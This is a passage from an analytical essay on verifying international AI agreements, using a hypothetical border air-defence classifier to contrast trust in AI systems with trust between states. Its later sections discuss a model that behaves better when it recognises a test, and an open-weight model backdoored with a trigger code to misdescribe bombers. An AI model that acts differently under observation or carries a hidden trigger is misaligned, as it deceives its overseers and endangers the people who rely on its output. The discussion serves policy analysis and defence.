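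| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | States already have the agencies | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

Features built into chips could give the most exact evidence. A chip can be designed to start only if its basic software carries an approved digital signature, and that software can record which model and data the chip processes. A protected computer could check the record and report to the verifier only whether the work was permitted. The UK AI Security Institute has tried some of these features in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, running safety tests while keeping each party's data secret. But researchers have often broken the security features of leading companies' chips. If a flaw could not be fixed,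 replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Power meters are simpler but less exact. They would support the same compute accounting that auditors could use inside companies. If a data centre drew more power than its declared work should need, the company would have to explain the difference. The verifier would also repeat random parts of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust, to check that the company has not invented work to account for the power. Researchers still have to find reliable ways to detect invented work.

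Methods that rely on people depend on how many know about a violation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people a violator needs. That may already be happening. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). However, people still build and maintain data centres, and they may notice if one does not officially exist.

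### Whether the layers are independent

Six weak methods can be strong in combination if they fail independently. If each method has a 30 per cent chance of detecting a violation, the probability that all six miss it is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent, so together they detect it about 88 per cent of the time.

Several of the layers that Baker and colleagues call "largely independent" share weaknesses. A violation is harder for whistleblowers, interviewers and spies to expose if the violator uses a small group of carefully chosen people. The technical methods are hard to apply to undeclared chips, because no one can attach a meter or a tap to a chip they haven't found. Baker and colleagues accept that chips designed to block forbidden work would not fully solve this, since states would first have to locate the chip factories, and perhaps older chips, by other means.

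If the three technical layers always succeed or fail together, and so do the three that depend on people, there are only two independent chances of detection, and the overall probability of detection falls from 88 to 51 per cent. If all six succeed or fail together, it falls to 30 per cent.

The layers can also strengthen each other. A state that wants to tamper with chips needs engineers, and any of them might reveal it. The real figure could be higher than a simple calculation of shared weaknesses suggests, but nobody has measured either the 30 per cent or how far the layers overlap. Baker and colleagues recommend letting skilled teams try to defeat the methods before states depend on them, which would help measure both.

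### Inspectors now or better hardware later

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024, posted in June 2025), Scher and Thiergart share much of this approach but put more weight on physical access. They consider how states could locate AI chips, confirm that known chips are not training a very large model, and check that a safety test examines the right model. Most of the methods they describe need years of research. In the meantime, they argue, inspectors could often substitute for technology that is not ready, for instance by counting chips and installing cameras to check that the chips stay in place.

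They also worry more about small data centres. Companies normally train large models in a few enormous facilities, but a state breaking an agreement could divide the work among many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. One of their proposals is to limit how much data can flow between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could then still answer users' questions, which takes little outside communication, but could not efficiently join other groups to train a large model.

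*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) agrees that states could start physical inspections now, but notes that these inspections are labour-intensive and cannot provide the continuous monitoring that treaty-grade company audits would also require.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that could monitor a data centre continuously. It would sit on the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world and compute a hash, or digital fingerprint, of all the data passing through them. The verifier would receive only the hashes. It could later pick some at random and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, which would check whether the data match the hashes and the declared work.

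This addresses Coe and Vaynman's trade-off because the verifier gets evidence of cheating without seeing the data. The operator can also watch the line that carries the hashes to make sure nothing else is sent over it. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. If the operator misreports one record in 1,000, a random check of 3,200 records will find at least one false record 96 per cent of the time.

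Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design depends on other people guarding the building to ensure that no cable or radio link bypasses the device. It also needs a reliable way to repeat AI computations, which do not always give exactly the same result twice. The device cannot find a hidden data centre.

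*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests developing verification methods through American export controls, which already restrict who can buy advanced chips. For example, an auditor could direct a live video tour of a foreign data centre to confirm that the chips are there. This would provide practical experience, but only with buyers who have a strong reason to cooperate because they want more chips. A rival state that makes its own chips has less to lose by refusing.

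### Finding chips that nobody has declared

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for verifying and enforcing AI agreements. They found that the proposals focus most on chips that inspectors already monitor, and less on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as AI developers learn to do more with less computing power.

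New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. If states tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden ones only when an agreement began. However, Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether this is technically possible, not whether governments and companies would allow it.

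The initial search would be difficult. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to Chinese owners or smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Even 200,000 chips could form 40 groups of 5,000, each large by Baker and colleagues' definition. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but they may miss smaller ones. A group of 5,000 chips could fall below that limit.

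### "Pacing the Frontier" and what governments have done

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools of this kind. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It says that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the "technical and governance tools" to slow down together. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines.

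The letter asks for the ability to slow AI development, not for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to use if slowing down ever becomes necessary. This makes the letter easier to sign, but verification methods that take years to develop will not be ready if governments wait for an emergency to start work on them. Schulman wrote that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

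OpenAI responded that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Hendrix (2026), in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, writes that it came amid a rush of news about cyberattacks by AI agents and other misuse.

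Governments have moved more slowly towards checking each other. The White House accord, reached two months after the letter, provides for auditors to examine companies but not for states to inspect each other. The United States and China have not joined the Paris Call, though an agreement on frontier AI would need their cooperation most. The global framework that António Guterres requested leaves states to decide what its overseers could inspect.

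Cankaya and colleagues quote an earlier remark by the US vice-president, JD Vance, that explains some of the hesitation. Asked about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know the answer, because China might not pause as well. Verification could show whether China had paused, but it could not make either country want to pause, especially if one of them expected a small lead in AI to become permanent.

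### What verification can miss and how states could abuse it

Even if checks on computing power were perfect, a model trained within the agreed limit could still be dangerous. Better algorithms can produce the same abilities with fewer chips, and some models become more capable when they spend longer reasoning about a question, without any new training. Baker and colleagues therefore do not expect such limits to work indefinitely. They see verification as a way to understand the most advanced models, and to prepare defences against them, before the same abilities become widely available.

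Verification could also give governments and inspectors dangerous powers. If chips work only with permission, whoever grants it could shut down a rival's hospitals as well as its forbidden research. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action, and advise against developing better lie detectors for interviews because governments could use them on anyone. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include monitoring where AI researchers work, which a repressive state could easily use against its critics. Baker and colleagues want to limit verification to very large uses of AI chips, partly to keep governments out of everyone else's computers.

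That limit would not cover the border system. A classifier for radar tracks may need only a few chips, so state A could comply with every rule on frontier AI and still connect the classifier to missile launchers. The two states would need a separate agreement allowing each side's inspectors to examine the cables on the other's launchers. Since A could plug in a cable an hour after the inspectors left, B would also want to leave a sensor in place, just as inspectors stayed on site at Votkinsk.

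## How trust in a state differs from trust in a system

A sensor on the launcher cables could show state B that the border system cannot fire missiles, but not whether state A's government plans to order an attack anyway. CSET's *Trusted Partners*, a brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes trust in a military AI system as confidence that its conclusions are reliable and that it can accomplish defined tasks. Marijan notes that scholars define trust between states as the expectation that another party has good intentions and will act reliably. B therefore has to judge A's intentions, which is not necessary when deciding whether to trust an aircraft classifier.

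### The two kinds of trust compared

| | State A's officers and their AI system | State B and state A |
|---|---|---|
| What the trusting party expects | Performance, such as few false flags | Good faith, such as keeping a promise when breaking it would pay |
| Effect of being trusted | None on the classifier, though officers may check it less | A may return the trust or exploit it |
| Who holds the evidence | The company, the ministry and the laboratory | Mostly A |
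| Repeating a test | The laboratory can replay the same radar tracks | Nobody can replay a crisis |
| Exposure | The officers can lose, but the classifier cannot | Each state can harm the other |
| Who can punish failure | The ministry or a court can penalise the company | Other states can, usually at some cost to themselves |
| Repairing trust | Correct the fault and repeat the tests | Explain, compensate and give up something a hostile state would keep |

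Companies fall between systems and states. The company behind the border system chooses what to disclose, as a state does, but a court can order it to hand over its emails.

Some of the evidence B wants may not exist. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could reassure rivals who fear its AI. One obstacle is that a government's aims can change as it gains power, even if its leaders stay the same. A's leaders might sincerely promise never to attack, then change their minds once they have a system that would let them win.

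### Estimated failure rates and chosen conduct

Engineers estimate how often a system fails, and a clean record can be good evidence for that estimate. The same record can be poor evidence about a state, because a state chooses how to behave knowing what others can see.

Suppose the border has been quiet for 1,000 days, and B began by thinking A equally likely to be peaceful or hostile. If a hostile A attacked at random, with a 1 in 500 chance each day, it would get through 1,000 days without attacking only 13.5 per cent of the time. The probability that A is peaceful would then be

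0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.135) = 0.88.

But a hostile government would wait until B had moved its aircraft away, or until its own new system was ready, rather than choose the day at random. If a patient, hostile A would also have kept the peace on all 1,000 days, B has learned nothing from them and the probability is still 0.5.

A state can also work against the checks. Scher and Thiergart plan for governments that spend billions of dollars on evading verification. Fog raises the classifier's error rate, but it doesn't change in response to the laboratory's methods or testing schedule.

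The distinction blurs if B's pilots exploit the classifier's faults, because the rate at which it misses bombers then depends on their choices.

### A peaceful state with an unreliable system

Suppose state A wants only to avoid a surprise attack, but its AI system is poor. UNIDIR (2023) warns that AI that isn't robust enough can quickly malfunction, which can lead states to miscalculate and escalate. If A shoots down one of state B's airliners, B has to decide whether it was an accident.

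Say B thinks A is 90 per cent likely to be peaceful. A peaceful A with this system has a 2 per cent chance of shooting down an airliner by mistake in a given year, and a hostile A has a 10 per cent chance of shooting one down deliberately. After an airliner is lost, the probability that A is peaceful is

(0.9 × 0.02)/(0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.64.

Suppose A buys a much better system, which reduces the chance of an accident to 0.1 per cent. If an airliner is still lost, the probability that A is peaceful falls to 8 per cent, because a mistake is now a much less likely explanation. B is still safer with the better system, since accidents are 20 times rarer. But the more convincingly A has advertised its system's accuracy, the harder it will be for A to persuade B that a real accident wasn't deliberate.

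A would need evidence about the particular incident, such as the control-room log and the raw radar. In a policy brief from an Australian research project, collected in Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks recommends that states be open about their reviews of AI errors. In her view, a state that uses force because of an AI error will probably break international law unless its mistake was honest and objectively reasonable or it has another recognised excuse. If A's ministry knew that half of the system's flags were false and still let officers fire on them, the mistake might be honest but would hardly be reasonable. The system's test results would then be evidence about A's conduct.

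Deeks also suggests that adversaries may forgive human error more readily than machine error, so she advises states to hesitate before deploying systems that are no more accurate than people. If she is right about forgiveness, A also has a diplomatic reason to blame the officer who confirmed the flag, even if the system was mainly at fault.

### A hostile state with a reliable system

If A intends to attack, every improvement in its system makes B less safe. The laboratory's excellent results reassure A's officers but alarm B. This is like the security dilemma, except that B's fears about A's intentions are correct.

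Patell and Guest examine a far larger version of this problem. They doubt that it is technically possible for one country to use very powerful AI to dominate all others, as some writers expect, but point out that a rival that expected such dominance might start a war to prevent it. They also explain why a costly signal may fail to reassure such a rival.

Suppose a peaceful A would gain 5 from persuading B not to attack first, and a hostile A would gain the same 5 plus another 20 from its own later attack. A peaceful A would spend up to 5 on a gesture of goodwill, but a hostile A would spend that much too, so B can't tell from the gesture which one it faces. If A instead placed assets worth 25 with a neutral party and lost them only if it attacked, a peaceful A would expect to get them back, while a hostile A would lose more than it could gain by attacking.

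Patell and Guest think such deposits are among the more promising signals, but governments have little experience with them, and the gains from overwhelming power might exceed any deposit. Patell and Guest are more hopeful when a rival is unsure about both the technology and the other side's aims, because modest reassurance may then be enough to prevent war.

B's ability to respond to an attack also affects how dangerous its fear becomes. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear-armed states seem less likely to adopt AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed when they are more confident that they could retaliate after a first strike. Even if A's better classifier never makes a mistake, it could make B less confident that it could retaliate, and so lead B to automate its own defences too hastily.

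B might still want to help A avoid accidents, for instance by giving A radar recordings of B's airliners so that the classifier would mistake fewer of them for bombers. But the same recordings would help A pick out the real bombers. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) discusses this trade-off using the example of permissive action links, controls against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States cooperated with the Soviet Union on them because a safer rival made the United States safer too. With AI, RAND suggests that it may be safer to discuss incident reporting and risk management than to give technical help.

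### A model that behaves differently in tests

The general-purpose model that writes the officers' summaries may recognise a test and behave better during it. Arms inspectors have the same problem, because their visits may change what they find. Some remedies apply to both, such as unannounced checks and monitoring during real operations.

Testers have advantages over inspectors, though. They can copy the model, start it 10,000 times from the same point and change one detail each time, such as a file name that suggests a test. They can also replay a whole night's messages from the control room, so that the test looks almost exactly like real use. Inspectors cannot rerun a government's decisions to see what it would have done without an inspection.

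A model can behave this way without planning to deceive anyone. Training may have rewarded careful behaviour in situations that look like tests. Either way, the laboratory has to argue that the model could not tell the test from real use, much as B's inspectors would have to argue that A did not know which launcher they would choose.

### An open-weight model from a rival state

Now suppose the company built its summary tool on an open-weight model from a developer in state B. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numerical settings fixed in training, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. State A can run its copy on computers with no outside connection. B's developer then cannot change that copy, switch it off or read what the officers type, all of which it could do if the model ran on its own servers.

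A can also test the file as often as it likes, but it did not see the training. B's government might have pressed the developer to train the model to describe bombers as airliners when a flight plan contains a certain code, which B would send on the night of an attack. If the code has ten letters and digits, there are 36¹⁰ possibilities, or about 3.7 million billion. Passing 3,000 ordinary tests would still support a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 for ordinary flight plans, but not for those containing the code.

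The officers therefore need protection that does not depend on the model's honesty. A false summary can do less harm if the model cannot remove a flag, and if the classifier's result and the raw radar always appear beside the summary. Altering the model is less certain to work. Patell and Guest note that anyone with a model's settings can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. But this does not show that A could remove a hidden code it had not found. Any safety claims the developer made for the original model would also no longer cover A's altered version.

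B doesn't need a hidden code, because it has the same file. It can privately try thousands of radio messages on its own copy until it finds wording that produces misleading summaries, then save that wording for a real attack.

### Whether assurance passes upwards

State A might offer B an argument that begins with its laboratory's results:

1. The company's systems do what it claims.
2. A company whose systems do what it claims is reliable.
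3. A state that gets its AI from reliable companies will use AI responsibly.
4. A state that uses AI responsibly deserves its neighbours' trust.

Good systems are weak evidence that a company is reliable, because the laboratory may have examined only the best ones. A company that published its own failed tests would give better evidence of its honesty. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to develop a safety case for whole organisations, which would combine evidence about AI systems, computing hardware and governance. Such a case would greatly strengthen the inference from systems to a company, but it would still be about the company.

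A reliable company also cannot make its customer responsible. A's army stands between the company and A's government, and it decides who may fire and how long officers have to check a flag. If its commanders accept a low probability that a flag is right, they can misuse an excellent product. In its work on military command, RUSI calls trust at the level of the organisational ecosystem the most difficult, and arguably the most critical, dimension.

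Rivals do draw conclusions about a state from its companies, but these may not be the ones A hopes for. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military researchers who treated Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power after its AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. B might likewise treat a very favourable audit of A's supplier as evidence of A's military strength.

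The last step confuses skill with good intentions. Suppose A promises never to shoot down an airliner. B thinks A is 60 per cent likely to mean it, and A's system would allow A to keep the promise 99 per cent of the time. The probability that the promise will hold is 0.6 × 0.99, or about 59 per cent. A perfect system would raise this only to 60 per cent, while one that allowed A to keep the promise only half the time would lower it to 30 per cent. Once the system works well, good news about it can therefore add very little to B's confidence in the promise, although bad news can still greatly reduce it.

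*Conditional Values* (2026) criticises the assumption that people who trust institutions will also trust AI. Some people welcome AI because they expect institutions to govern it well, but others welcome it because they think institutions are corrupt or biased and imagine that machines would be less so. One of the Australian project's briefs describes Paul Lushenko's survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which found that regulatory oversight, particularly at the international level, affected their trust in AI. Neither finding shows that people's trust in AI was justified.

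### What a rival can confirm

Some evidence about A's system would be useful to B if B could check it. If B's technicians could examine the running system, they could compare the model's hash from one visit to the next to see whether the model had changed. For cases where auditors cannot read the model file, Brundage and colleagues propose using statistical signatures to confirm that the model in use is the one the auditors examined.

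B can also rely on an audit finding if it does not have to take the auditor's word for it. For the highest assurance level, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors may need security clearances and representatives from more than one country. In January 2026 they judged such audits infeasible, so for now B could probably check only a few narrow claims itself.

B may confirm a claim and still not learn what it needs to know. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule achieves its purpose. For example, A could prove that its classifier meets every accuracy target in an agreement that does not cover when A may fire.

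Secret programmes make assurance harder still, because B would have to establish that the AI systems it knew A had were harmless and that there were no others. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively hides its data centres, others cannot rule out secret sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If inspectors cannot find such sites, they monitor only the computing power that states "choose to show".

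A state might even put its data centres under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, a 2026 paper, finds that training runs on the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips would be technically feasible there, though only under demanding conditions. No single detection method would rule out such a run, but combining methods would make it much harder to hide. A second version of the border classifier, by contrast, would need only a few computers in a basement, and B would have almost no chance of finding them.

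### Whether one word should cover both

There is a good case for using a single notion of trust for systems and states. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) explains that philosophers often analyse trust as a relation between someone who trusts, a trusted party and something that party is expected to do. This covers both an officer trusting a classifier to flag bombers and B trusting A to keep its aircraft away from the border. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) adds that trust in AI is most commonly defined as a willingness to be vulnerable to a system's actions under uncertainty. This definition follows the logic of research on trust between people, which concerns perceptions of ability, benevolence and integrity.

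Using one notion of trust for systems, organisations and states encourages people to ask about both ability and good faith at every level. Analysts who considered only intentions would miss the danger from a peaceful government that cannot control its own weapons, and those who considered only performance would miss hidden code in a capable model supplied by someone who wants it to fail. The threshold for relying on a system's flag has the same mathematical form as the threshold for cooperating with a neighbouring state.

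*Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports that critics call talk of trustworthy AI a marketing ploy by industry and politicians. Using the word "trust" for both systems and states can also lead governments to choose the wrong remedy. If diplomats say that states A and B lack "trust in AI", a minister may pay for more testing and expect tension to fall. But if B fears an attack by A, successful tests could increase that fear.

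Marijan's concession that trust by design cannot solve strategic deception supports this objection, as does the brief's remark that technical fixes alone cannot resolve distrust between major powers. These are large exceptions for a formula meant to work between states, since hostile states have the most reason to deceive each other. Scher and Thiergart also use "trust" in nearly the opposite sense from Marijan, calling compliance "trust-backed" when other countries cannot verify it.

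The case against using the word "trust" for both systems and states is stronger in policy, because a mistake about which kind of trust is missing can make a rival more afraid. But separate vocabularies would not help with an open-weight model from a rival state, where a question about the system is also a question about the government. Negotiators would do better to say exactly what each party is relying on the other to do. An inspector can check "A will not connect the border system to its launchers before 31 August", but not "B trusts A". Assured reliance can cover specific claims of this kind about systems, organisations and states.

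Assurance cannot show that state A wishes state B no harm. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, writing in Erskine's collection, think AI might help leaders in a crisis notice that an opponent is acting out of fear, but that it cannot replace the trust people build by meeting face to face. The presidents of A and B might learn more about each other's intentions from several years of such meetings than from any audit of the border system, although neither could vouch for a successor's intentions.
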